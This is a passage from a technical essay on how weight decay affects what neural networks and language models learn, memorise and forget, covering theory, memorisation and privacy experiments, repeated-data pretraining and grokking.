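Scale invariance alone can't explain such a close match, because transformers, the networks behind most language models, are not fully scale-invariant. For example, each block adds its output to its input, so rescaling that input affects the two parts differently. Liu and colleagues made the network more nearly scale-invariant by fixing the learned gains in the normalisation layers, but the match got worse, with the average difference rising from 0.0052 to 0.0184. They did not determine why.

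Their results also explain why the loss is often higher at first with decay than without it, but lower by the end. D’Angelo and colleagues had attributed this to the higher effective learning rate, which makes the early steps noisier but moves the model further from its random start. The noise then subsides as the learning rate falls. Liu and colleagues reproduced the reversal by controlling the norm directly.

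Two other recent papers take a similar view of decay. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) treats overfitting as unlikely in modern training and gives stability and a lower final loss as decay's main benefits. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) goes further and considers much of the early work on decay invalid for modern problems. These papers show that the view has spread, but they add little independent evidence for "never".

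The word "seldom", which D'Angelo and colleagues use in their conclusion, fits the evidence better. The K-FAC result is a counterexample, though few people train large models that way. The language-model experiments used roughly one pass over the data, and D'Angelo and colleagues acknowledge that they ran nothing at truly large scale. A model trained for many passes over a small collection of text can overfit, and those experiments do not rule out that an ordinary penalty would help it.

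### What a falling norm implies about old content

A falling norm is therefore not evidence that a network has lost anything it learned. Matching loss curves can't show whether it has either, because the loss is averaged over a great deal of text, and two models with nearly identical curves could have memorised different telephone numbers. Suppose a model lost the plumber's number, and its probability for each of the seven digits fell from near 1 to one in ten. The loss on each digit would rise by about 2.3, or 16 in total. Averaged over a million tokens, that is 0.000016, about 300 times smaller than the difference that Liu and colleagues measured between their runs with and without decay.

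There is better evidence that decay changes which solution training reaches. The drop from 17% to 8% error is one example. Another comes from model merging, in which researchers average the weights of separately trained networks. *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (2025) found that image classifiers trained with more decay gained more accuracy from merging, until too much decay made both training and merging fail. The proposed reason is again the higher effective learning rate.

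The effects of decay also depend on a network's architecture. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, measured the curvature of the loss in the direction where it is greatest. In a network of fully connected layers trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, enough decay made this curvature settle at about 80, whereas the standard calculation predicts almost 100. In convolutional networks, decay mainly damped the curvature's oscillations. Neither this study nor the merging experiments tracked whether a particular piece of learned content disappeared.

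The effective learning rate also complicates follow-up tests, such as relearning tests. Smaller weights alone can make relearning faster, so the comparison model that was never taught the content should have the same weight norm as the decayed model.

Training two copies further, one with decay and one without, has a similar problem as a test of erasure. If the copy with decay loses the plumber's number sooner, decay may have erased the number directly, or it may have raised the effective learning rate so that new examples overwrote the number faster. A third copy, trained without decay but at the same effective learning rate as the copy with decay, would help separate these explanations. If the third copy loses the number just as quickly, faster overwriting is enough to explain the loss.

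## Which learned patterns should weight decay wear away, according to theory?

When the size of the weights affects a network's output, weight decay changes what the network computes. Simple models predict that decay removes patterns that no longer appear in the training data and weakens those that appear only rarely, whether or not anyone wants to keep them. In networks that multiply weights together, it can remove rare patterns entirely.

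### One weight per pattern

In linear regression, the model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Put the training inputs in a table X, with one row per example, and the correct answers in a list y. With an L2 penalty, training minimises

½‖Xw − y‖² + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The first term is half the sum of the squared errors, and the second is the penalty. Suppose each example sets one input to 1 and all the others to 0, so that the weights don't affect one another. Take an input that appears in s² examples, and let w* be the weight that fits those examples best. The part of the loss that depends on its weight w is then, apart from a constant,

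½s²(w − w*)² + (λ/2)w²

The slope is zero where s²(w − w*) + λw = 0, so the weight settles at

w = s²/(s² + λ) · w*

A pattern's strength in the data, s², is the sum, over all the examples, of the squared amount of the pattern in each. If the examples mix several inputs, the patterns are combinations of inputs. Weight decay leaves a pattern with a fraction s²/(s² + λ) of its weight, which is Krogh and Hertz's A/(A + λ) in another notation. With λ = 1, a pattern of strength 100 keeps 99% of its weight and a pattern of strength 1 keeps half.

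The link from the plumber's name to his number has strength 1 if his page appears once in the training data, and strength 100 if it appears on 100 websites. Weight decay therefore leaves a private number on 100 pages with 99% of its weight, but leaves a correct and useful fact on only one page with half.

Most training programs average the loss over the examples rather than summing it, so a pattern's strength becomes its share of the data. A page that makes up one-millionth of the data would then have a strength of 0.000001, and with λ = 0.1 the formula predicts that almost none of it will survive. Yet language models do reproduce some rare passages. Adam enlarges small gradients, and many runs end before the weights settle. The formula is therefore more useful for ranking patterns than for predicting how much of each will survive.

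In the same model, suppose training without decay has fitted the plumber's page with a weight of 1, and no other example uses that input. Once somebody deletes the page, the pattern has strength 0 and its weight receives no gradient, so the weight stays at 1 without decay and shrinks as (1 − ηλ)^t with decay. Weights for patterns still in the data approach their final values much faster. With η = 0.001, λ = 1 and a strength of 100, the gap between a weight and its final value shrinks by about 10% per step, compared with 0.1% for the absent pattern. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, derive both solutions for gradient flow, an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

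In linear regression, the erasure is complete in the limit of long training. The penalised loss has exactly one minimum, so the model converges to the same weights as one trained from scratch on the remaining data, which meets the "gold standard" of machine unlearning.

Part of this also holds for deep networks. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues, 2026) reviews an identity that holds for any linear layer trained by plain gradient descent. The layer's weights equal their starting values plus one update per training input, and each update changes the layer's response to a new input in proportion to the overlap between the two inputs. If the plumber's prompt does not overlap with any later training data, then without decay the layer keeps responding to it as before. In practice, inputs usually overlap somewhat, and earlier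 layers also change what reaches this one, so new data can disturb an old pattern even without decay.

The idea of using the data to find expendable patterns dates back to at least 1991, when Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues considered removing from a linear classifier the directions in which the training inputs vary least. Setting the weight of such a direction to zero barely raises the error on the training data, but it can still matter a great deal to someone who later asks about a rare case that depends on that direction.

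### When a network multiplies weights

A single weight under decay shrinks smoothly, and a weakly supported pattern keeps part of its weight indefinitely. The result changes if the network passes a pattern through two weights in a row, a and b, so that the strength of the learned pattern is their product, p = ab. Decay acts on a and b separately, and the penalty is (λ/2)(a² + b²). Since

a² + b² = (|a| − |b|)² + 2|ab|

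the penalty is at least λ|p|, and it equals λ|p| when a and b are the same size. The network can always make them the same size without changing p, so penalising the two squares amounts to penalising the absolute value of the product.

Suppose the data would set p to 1 in the absence of decay. Training then minimises ½s²(p − 1)² + λ|p|, and the pattern ends at

p = max(1 − λ/s², 0)

With λ = 1, the two cases compare as follows.

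| Strength in the data (s²) | Kept with a single weight | Kept with a product of two weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 91% | 90% |
| 2 | 67% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0 |

The difference comes from the slope of the penalty. For a single weight the slope is λw, which fades as the weight shrinks, so even weak support can stop it before it reaches zero. For the product the slope is λ at every size. If the data can't match that push, the pattern keeps shrinking until nothing is left. (At strength 1, exactly on the threshold, it approaches zero very slowly.)

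The threshold also depends on how large the pattern would be without decay. If p would be 0.1 instead of 1 without decay, the pattern survives only if s² is above 10λ. Weight decay therefore deletes faint patterns more easily than pronounced ones supported by the same number of examples.

A pattern with no support fades exponentially whether it is held in a single weight or a product of two weights, but the product fades faster because both factors shrink. With the pretraining settings used earlier (η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1), the product halves in about 11,550 steps and the single weight in about 23,100.

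The same argument applies to a whole hidden unit. If w is the list of weights into a ReLU unit and a is the weight out of it, doubling w and halving a leaves the unit's contribution unchanged, so the smallest penalty for a given contribution is λ|a|‖w‖. This is again an absolute-value penalty, so decay can remove an entire unit whose contribution the data barely support, even though, as Hanson and Pratt objected, decay shrinks large and small weights at the same rate.

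The argument needs the size of each factor to affect the output, so it fails for weights that feed a normalisation layer.

### Low-rank attention matrices

Language models contain many products of this kind. An attention layer lets a model use earlier tokens when it processes the current one. The layer is made up of parts called heads. Each head scores the relevance of earlier tokens using the product of a key matrix and a query matrix, and computes the information it passes on using the product of a value matrix and a projection matrix.

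Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each of which turns one combination of inputs into one combination of outputs. The sizes of these patterns are the matrix's singular values, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, extended the two-weight argument to products of two matrices. They proved that every local minimum of the loss with an L2 penalty on matrices A and B is also a local minimum of the loss with a penalty on the sum of the singular values of ABᵀ, when ABᵀ is limited to the ranks that A and B allow. A penalty on that sum tends to push small singular values to exactly zero.

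In a two-layer linear network with standardised, uncorrelated inputs and enough hidden units, weight decay of strength λ deletes every singular value below λ and subtracts λ from the rest. With singular values of 0.2, 0.6 and 1 and λ = 0.5, the network would lose the smallest pattern and keep the other two at 0.1 and 0.5. A network with one weight matrix instead of two would keep all three, each divided by 1 + λ.

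The penalties can coincide before training finishes. With two weights, the loss gradient changes a² and b² by equal amounts, so only decay affects their difference, which shrinks as e^(−2λt). Kobayashi and colleagues proved the matrix version for gradient flow, provided that the weights stay bounded. This exponential decline can still be slow. For plain gradient descent at the pretraining settings above, the difference would halve every 11,550 steps, which is as slow as the fading itself.

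Their proof for the L2 penalty needs further simplifying assumptions to cover AdamW, so they also measured the effect by training language models with 125 million parameters, varying the decay on the attention layers separately from the rest. They measured rank as the fraction of singular values needed to make up 95% of the total. This fraction fell steadily as decay increased, and was noticeably lower at λ = 0.1 than with no decay. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found the same trend in a more modern setup, but there λ = 0.1 left the attention matrices close to full rank.

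The lost rank was sometimes useful. When Kobayashi and colleagues applied their strongest decay to the other layers, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 11.63 without decay on the attention layers, 11.52 with λ = 0.1 and 11.58 with λ = 0.25. The increase from λ = 0.1 to λ = 0.25 is about the size of the measurement error, but it appeared at all five levels of decay they tried on the other layers. They asked whether the tendency towards low rank is "a feature or a bug". We cannot tell from a lower rank which facts or behaviours a model has lost.

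In the published weights of LLaMA 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the paired matrices were also mostly close to balanced, as the theory predicts. This is consistent with decay having limited the rank, but there was no copy trained without decay for comparison.

### Drifting among equally good fits

A large network can usually fit its training data in many ways, and which one it learns affects what it does with new inputs. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) illustrates this with a model that has two weights and one training example, 1 + 1 = 2. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so any weights that add up to 2 fit the example perfectly. Training starts at (−1, 1). The gradient moves both weights by equal amounts, and within about ten steps they are near (0, 2), with almost no error.

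At (0, 2) the model doubles the second number, so it gives 10 for 3 + 5. Over a few hundred steps, weight decay then moves the weights along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 to (1, 1), where the squared norm is 2 instead of 4 and the model adds any two numbers correctly.

The training example fits both rules equally well, and the model ends up at (1, 1) only because those weights have a smaller norm. If the true rule had been to double the second number, the model would have had the right answer at step ten, and decay would then have worn it away.

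Smaller norms often go with more general rules, because one weight shared by many examples can add less to the norm than a separate weight for each. Suppose 100 examples share one input, each also has an input of its own, and the correct answer is always 1. A model that memorised them could give each example's own input a weight of 1 and the shared input a weight of 0, for a squared norm of 100. The fit with the smallest norm gives the shared input a weight of 0.99 and each of the others about 0.01, for a squared norm of 0.99. Decay moves the model from the first fit to the second without changing its answers on the training examples.

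If we add one more example that has the shared input but a correct answer of 0, its own weight has to cancel the shared one and is about −0.98 in the smallest-norm fit. The plumber's number is an exception of this kind. No rule produces its digits with a smaller weight norm, so a small amount of decay won't remove them while the page stays in the data.

Musat, and independently Boursier and colleagues, proved similar results for non-linear models. With very small λ, training at first proceeds almost as if there were no decay, until the network reaches a set of equally good fits. It then drifts along that set in the direction that reduces the norm fastest. Close to the set, the loss gradient pushes the weights straight back towards it and has almost no component along it, so decay alone moves the weights along the set.

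The drift takes on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps, which is about 33,000 at the pretraining settings above and 10 million in the short fine-tune considered earlier (η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.01). Experiments roughly support this dependence on λ. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) found that small transformers took 1,090 epochs to succeed on unseen arithmetic problems with λ = 0.1 and 83 with λ = 2, a thirteenfold drop for a twentyfold increase in λ. At λ = 10, however, all the attention heads collapsed to the same pattern.

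Boursier and colleagues show the drift removing content in a model trained to fill in a table from half of its entries. The true 20 by 20 table had rank 3, but the model could represent rank 10. Training quickly fitted the known entries using large singular values for all ten patterns, and the missing entries were badly wrong. Much later, seven of the singular values decayed towards zero and the other three approached the true ones, while the known entries stayed correct. The fit with the smallest norm was also the true one in this case, largely because the experimenters had chosen a simple table.

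Both proofs rest on assumptions that large models don't meet:

- Training follows gradient flow, and λ approaches zero.
- The loss is smooth, which strictly rules out ReLU networks.
- Musat assumes squared error and a network that already fits every training example perfectly.
- Boursier and colleagues assume that the weights would stay bounded without decay. This excludes classifiers that can separate their training data perfectly, since their weights would keep growing.

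A language model is a classifier over tokens and never comes close to fitting its data perfectly in a single pass, so neither theorem covers it directly. Still, the predicted behaviour extends somewhat beyond the theorems' assumptions. Boursier and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 100 hidden units on ten points from a curve made of three ReLU pieces. The network fitted the points quickly, then drifted over many thousands of steps to a much simpler curve close to the original. Musat measured the updates of small ReLU networks learning modular addition (addition that keeps only a remainder). The updates matched the predicted direction best while performance on unseen problems was improving.

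### Scaling down to forget

The most explicit theoretical claim about forgetting appears in a footnote by Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang (2018) in *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers*. They proved that a three-layer network can learn a broad class of functions, and their training procedure includes a form of decay. They explain that training easily adds new information to a network but does not easily remove "false" information already there, and that scaling the network down allows it to forget.

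Allen-Zhu and colleagues use "false" information to mean artifacts of training itself, such as the effects of random batches. A wrong date that the training data keep repeating would not count. Their unusual procedure alternates many gradient steps with a slight reduction of the whole network's output, and it adds a separate penalty to the loss. After each reduction, the gradient steps can restore whatever the data still support, but nothing restores the artifacts. The footnote explains a step in a proof, and the researchers did not test whether any particular piece of information disappeared.

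### Why some unsupported patterns survive

That reasoning assumes that the debris has its own weights. Suppose a network has learned to link two names, the plumber's and a baker's, to two outputs, the name of their town and the digits 0142, which end both their phone numbers. One hidden unit carries all four links. Its two input weights and two output weights are all 1, so each link has strength 1 × 1 = 1.

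If we then delete the pages that give the plumber's number and the baker's town, the remaining data still support the links from the plumber to the town and from the baker to 0142, but contain nothing about the other two. The link from the plumber to 0142 uses the weight from the plumber's name, which the plumber's link to the town still requires, and the weight to 0142, which the baker's link to 0142 still requires. If each supported link has strength 100 in the data and λ = 1, all four links settle at 0.99, including the two that no data support.

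Spare capacity doesn't necessarily help. With a second hidden unit, the network could carry the two supported links separately and drop the others. But that arrangement also uses four weights of the same size, so it has the same norm and the same loss, and neither decay nor the gradient moves the network towards it. The gradient would still weaken the link if another page followed the plumber's name with different digits, but that would be overwriting rather than weight decay.

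When a model multiplies weights together, decay can also lead to more than one solution. The pairs of weights that satisfy ab = 1 form two separate curves, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Decay moves a network at (2, 0.5) to (1, 1) and a network at (−2, −0.5) to (−1, −1). The two networks end with the same product and the same norm, but the signs of their weights still depend on where training began.

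Boursier and colleagues prove only a local result of this kind for non-linear models. With small λ, the weights end near points where no small move along the connected set of fits would reduce the norm to first order. A fit with a smaller norm may exist elsewhere, and training may not reach it. In larger networks, different end points can give different answers to new inputs. A page that steered training towards one of them can therefore still affect the network after decay has removed the page's updates.

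## Does weight decay stop a network from memorising its training data?

At the strengths people normally use, weight decay does little to stop a network from memorising its training data. Much stronger decay can reduce memorisation, but it often makes the network worse at its task too. The case here is one where the plumber's page stays in the data, so each time training returns to it, the gradient restores some of what decay has taken from the digits. (The same is true of a false example that an attacker has planted.)

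### Random labels

The best-known evidence comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), in which Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 a label drawn at random from the ten classes. (This is not the Zhang group that wrote *Three Mechanisms*.) No rule connects such labels to the pictures, so a network has to memorise them. The group trained several networks without weight decay, then again with each network's default decay.

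| Network | Random labels fitted without decay | With decay |
|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% | 100% |
| Small AlexNet | 99.82% | Training failed to converge |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 100% | 100% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 99.34% | 99.21% |

On ImageNet, with 1.28 million photographs and 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels without decay and 87.8% with it. That is about 95,000 fewer labels, but the network still memorised more than 1.1 million. Adding dropout, another regulariser, raised the figure to 91.2%, so I doubt that differences of a few points mean much. Zhang and colleagues used only the default strengths, so their result doesn't show what much stronger decay would do.

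A small calculation helps to explain why accuracy on memorised examples barely moves. Take a two-class classifier in which one weight, w, serves a single example and nothing else, so the probability of the example's label is p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The loss gradient pushes w up by 1 − p, and decay pulls it down by λw, so the weight settles where

1 − p = λw

Raising λ from 0.002 to 1 makes decay 500 times as strong and lowers p, the network's confidence in the memorised label, from about 0.99 to about 0.6. The network still predicts that label for the example, because w stays above zero at any λ. It can predict another label only if something else in the network favours that label.

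Weight decay can stop a network from memorising false labels when there are only a few of them and the rest follow a rule. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) found that strong decay stopped small networks from memorising corrupted answers in modular arithmetic. Completely random labels differ because they follow no rule that the network could learn instead.

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tested a much wider range of weight decay, with λ from 0 to 1, and compared it with other regularisers. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, some with true labels and others with random ones, using a new network for each regulariser and strength. The ideal regulariser would keep the network from fitting random labels without lowering its accuracy on new, correctly labelled images. Dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at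 each training step, came closest, especially when the network was also trained on images altered to mislead it.

Arpit and colleagues describe the benefit as a limit on the speed of memorisation, so a network may still memorise the data with enough training. Slowing it down can be useful because, when they mixed true and random labels, the networks learned the general patterns first and fitted the random labels later, so training could stop in between. But they compared the regularisers on all-true and all-random labels, which doesn't show how well weight decay would separate the two in a mixed dataset.

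### Invented secrets

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment much closer to the case of the plumber's number. They added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to about 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small language model on the result. The model had about 600,000 weights and predicted text one character at a time. Random digits don't help it predict the rest of the text, so anything it learned about them is unintended memorisation. The researchers call such an inserted secret a canary.

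To measure how well the model knows the canary, they compare it with the same sentence containing every other nine-digit number. They rank all one billion versions by the probability the model gives them and compute

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true one)

The canary's exposure is about 30 if it ranks first and 1 if it ranks in the middle. Each extra unit halves the number of guesses that an attacker with access to the model would need to find it. For the seven digits of the plumber's number, the maximum exposure is about 23.3, and if the model ranked 555-0142 thousandth, its exposure would be 13.3.

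In one run, the canary ranked first and was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit. But the model's most likely first digit was 0, and the canary begins with 2, so choosing the most likely digit at each step would not have found the secret. Exposure is therefore a better test than simple prompting. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses it on fine-tuned language models to detect slight memorisation that their generated text does not reveal.

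Carlini and colleagues then tested whether regularisation would reduce memorisation. On the full dataset, the model was too small to overfit, and an L2 penalty changed neither its loss on unseen text nor its memorisation. They therefore trained on only the first 5% of the data, on which the model did overfit. The penalty now lowered the loss on unseen text, but they saw no effect on the canary's exposure.

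They also trained ten models at each dropout rate and found no statistically significant reduction in memorisation. When they quantised a trained model by rounding each weight to one of 256 values, the loss rose only from 1.18 to 1.19, and the canary still ranked first.

The timing of memorisation suggests why. In another run on 5% of the data, exposure rose fastest while the model was still improving on unseen text, and peaked at about the point where its loss on that text was lowest, before it began to overfit. If the model memorises the canary before it overfits, a method that reduces overfitting may take effect too late to prevent memorisation.

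Differentially private training did work. It limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise before updating the weights. The estimated exposure fell from 31 to between 1 and about 3. (The estimate can slightly exceed the true maximum of 30.) The loss on unseen text rose from 1.17 to 1.26 in the best private run. Private training limits what any one example can contribute, whereas weight decay shrinks the contributions of the canary and of ordinary English in the same proportion.

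I think this is the most direct evidence against the idea that weight decay prevents memorisation of individual secrets. But it is old, and the decay test used one small recurrent network, a type that transformers have largely replaced in language modelling.

### Guessing whether an example was in the training data

A model can leak information about an example without reproducing it. In a membership inference attack, someone looks at a model's output for an example and guesses whether the example was in the training data. This matters if the training data are one hospital's patient records, for example. The attack works because models tend to be more confident on examples they trained on.

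L2 penalties were among the first defences researchers tried against membership inference attacks. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) reported that its attack still worked against a model whose L2 penalty had improved its accuracy. The paper warned that a stronger penalty might defeat the attack but could greatly reduce accuracy.

Kaya, Hong and Dumitraş (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks*, measured this trade-off using two attacks that try to identify training examples. The first guesses that an example was in the training data if the model's loss on it is below the average training loss. The second trains a separate classifier to recognise training examples from the model's outputs. They scored both by the attacker's advantage, which is 0% for random guessing and 100% for perfect guessing. For a classifier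 of small pictures of clothing, their results were roughly as follows.

| Decay coefficient (λ) | Accuracy on new images | Advantage, loss attack | Advantage, classifier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 (baseline) | 92.6% | 9.6% | 8.3% |
| 0.0001 | 92.7% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 0.01 | 91.2% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 84.2% | 0.6% | 0% |

The decay that gave the best accuracy offered almost no protection. A hundred times as much decay gave a lot of protection but lowered accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points, which many people would accept. But randomly cropping the training images cut the loss attack's advantage by 81% while barely reducing accuracy. Decay also sometimes raised the classifier attack's advantage, by up to 35% in relative terms across the tasks studied.

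This was an easy task with little to leak. On CIFAR-100, *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) found that stronger decay made attacks less effective but lowered accuracy from 76% to 65% and then to 55%. A survey, *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021), cites work in which a large L2 penalty made attacks no better than random guessing, and cautions that regularisation may offer a poor trade-off between privacy and usefulness.

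Ordinary weight decay barely changes how well even recent attacks can identify training examples. *ImpMIA* (2025) measured its attack on CIFAR-10 by AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random training example above a random example from outside the training set. The AUC was 0.81 both with λ = 0.0001 and without decay. For language models, *LoRA-Leak* (2025) varied λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 during fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. The best attack's AUC changed by less than 0.01. Decay has little time to act in a typical fine-tune. If it did act strongly, it would shrink the added matrices towards zero, returning the model to its state before fine-tuning and erasing everything useful it had learned since.

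Even when an attack fails, a model may respond differently to its training images than to images it has not seen. Kaya and colleagues measured how much they had to alter an image before a network classified it with high confidence. Training and test images differed on this measure even when both attacks had failed completely. A later attacker might exploit that difference, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a network has not memorised an example.

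### Much stronger decay for repeated text

Language-model developers traditionally had enough text to train for about one pass over it. As text becomes scarcer relative to computing power, they may have to repeat it. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied an extreme case of this, using only 200 million tokens of web text and as many passes as proved useful.

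With the usual λ of 0.1, too many passes over the training data made a 300-million-parameter model worse on unseen text while its training loss kept falling. Using a larger model didn't fix this, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The researchers then tuned decay, learning rate and the number of passes together for each size. The best λ was 0.8 for 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for the two larger models. With these settings, larger models again did better than smaller ones.

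D'Angelo and colleagues' one-pass experiments on language models did not cover repeated text. The new result shows that weight decay can greatly reduce overfitting when text repeats. It doesn't settle whether this is due to the small weights themselves or the higher effective learning rate, though tuning the ordinary learning rate at λ = 0.1 did not have the same effect.

AdamW's update rule gives a rough estimate of how quickly such strong decay shrinks old updates. The best run for the 300-million-parameter model had a peak learning rate of 0.003 and made 16 passes of about 760 steps each. At the peak, decay removes nearly 0.5% of every weight per step, so an update from the plumber's page would keep less than 3% of its direct contribution to the weights by the time the model saw the page again. The learning rate then falls to zero along a cosine curve, and decay weakens with it. If the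 updates are otherwise equal in size, about 90% of the final weights come from the last six passes.

The model loses most of the direct contribution of the first ten passes, but the plumber's page appears in every pass, including the last six. Strong decay reduces how many repetitions count towards the final weights, though six may still be enough to memorise a telephone number.

Later work supports the basic finding. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) compared λ = 1 with λ = 0.1. The stronger decay gave a worse loss in a single pass at every compute budget, but it let models benefit from more repetition and eventually reach a lower loss. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also found that more repetition calls for more decay, up to λ = 1.6 in a model with 30 million parameters. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) adds that batch size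 makes a material difference, and its largest model has 1.5 billion parameters, so the same values of λ may not suit far larger models.

### The average gap and the single string

These experiments measure overfitting by comparing average loss on training text with average loss on unseen text. Weight decay shrinks this gap, and *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* found that the gap narrowed steadily as λ increased in a model with 1 billion parameters. But a model can narrow the gap by predicting millions of ordinary words slightly less confidently while still memorising the plumber's seven digits. In the run on 5% of the financial news, the L2 penalty reduced overfitting but did not change the canary's exposure.

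Carlini and colleagues also trained many versions of a larger language model on Wikipedia text containing five copies of a canary. Some versions predicted unseen text about equally well but had memorised the canary to very different degrees. A developer could therefore choose settings that reduce memorisation with little loss in prediction quality, but only by measuring memorisation directly.

Kim and colleagues averaged the predictions of several models and found that the best combinations usually used models trained with half as much weight decay and twice as many passes over the data as the best single model. Each model was probably more overfitted to its training text, yet together they predicted unseen text better. Kim and colleagues suggest that the models learn different things from the data. The group's average loss is therefore weak evidence of what any one model has memorised.

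The closest recent work on decay and verbatim text is by Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They split each training update of the Pythia language models into the parts due to a memorised passage, to other text and to weight decay, and calculated how each part changed the loss on the passage. For a small step, the change due to decay is approximately

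−ηλ(w · ∇ℓ)

where ℓ is the loss on the passage and w · ∇ℓ multiplies each weight by its gradient and adds up the results. If this sum is negative, decay raises the loss and works against the memory. If it is zero, decay has no immediate effect on the passage. (It is always zero in a fully scale-invariant network, where the gradient is at right angles to the weights.)

Eichin and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. For passages that occurred more than five times in the training data, weight decay weakened memorisation throughout training, mostly in the lower layers, and repetition kept restoring it. For memorised passages that occurred five times or fewer, the effect in those layers almost disappeared in the second half of training. In the largest models, weight decay even helped memorisation slightly on average.

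This doesn't necessarily contradict the theory that decay removes rarely supported patterns first, because the researchers chose passages that the finished models could still recite. Rare passages that decay had already removed would not be in that sample, so the result may only show that the remaining ones are hard to remove. The researchers also reconstructed the updates from saved checkpoints, leaving out Adam's running average of the gradient, and did not train models with different values of λ. Their calculation describes how decay acts on a memory at a given moment, so it can't be used to work out how many passages a model would have memorised with more decay or none.

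Changing the loss can prevent memorisation without relying on weight decay to counteract the gradient. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, describes training with Goldfish Loss, which leaves selected tokens out of the loss so that the model is not trained to predict them. The developers inserted passages from old books into the training data at different frequencies. In the models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, verbatim recall stayed at baseline however often the passages had appeared.

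## Why do some networks drop memorised answers after learning the rule?

Some small networks memorise their training examples, then learn the rule behind them, and then lose the memorised answers even though the examples are still in the training data. This can happen when following the rule requires smaller weights than memorising. Weight decay speeds up the change and in some networks seems to be necessary for it. But in the clearest case of a network dropping memorised content, the decay per step was thousands of times stronger than in language-model training.

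Most of the experiments use modular addition. For example, 100 + 50 modulo 113 is 150 − 113 = 37. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on all the rest. Often the network gets every training pair right early, fails on the unseen pairs for thousands of steps, and then suddenly gets those right too. Researchers call this late success "grokking".

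### How a network adds on a clock face

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how one of these networks adds numbers modulo 113. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the possible pairs, using AdamW with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. Training lasted 40,000 epochs, each a single step on the whole training set.

The trained network treats numbers as angles. On a clock face with 113 positions, the number a sits at an angle of 2πa/113, and adding b means turning by another 2πb/113. The network uses five such clocks, on which the hand turns 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as fast. For each possible answer c, its score is close to a weighted sum of

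cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over those five values of k, which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies. For the right answer every cosine is 1, so with equal weights the sum is 5. For an answer that is one too low, the sum is about −2. (A single clock with k = 1 would barely separate the two, since the wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1.)

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) reports grokking in a set of 50 training runs on a related task, combining rearrangements of five objects. The networks used a more general form of the same method, but the components they used varied from run to run.

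### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

A network that gets a training pair right may have memorised the answer or worked it out using the rule. Nanda and colleagues could tell these apart at any point in training because they knew the key frequencies. For the restricted loss, they kept only the key frequencies in the network's output, which shows how well the rule works alone. For the excluded loss, they removed the key frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs. If the network still does well without them, it must be relying on memorised answers.

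| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

(A circuit is a part of the network that carries out one computation.) The network had therefore learned most of the rule well before it could answer pairs it hadn't been trained on. It answered those correctly only during cleanup, when the memorising part faded. That part doesn't help with pairs outside the training data.

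Nanda and colleagues attribute cleanup, the stage when the network drops its memorised answers, to weight decay. The memorising circuit and the rule circuit both fit the training pairs, but the rule circuit does so with smaller weights, so decay favours it. The sum of the squared weights fell during circuit formation, then fell sharply during cleanup. Grokking was slower with less decay and did not happen without decay or another regulariser.

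That last result is weaker evidence about cleanup than it looks. The excluded loss never rose in the run without decay, which suggests that the rule circuit never formed and so could not replace the memorised answers. Switching decay off at epoch 9,400 and checking whether the memorising part stays would be a more direct test. Decay is also not the only regulariser that can produce grokking. Dropout did so in every run at rates of 0.2 and 0.5, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights never did.

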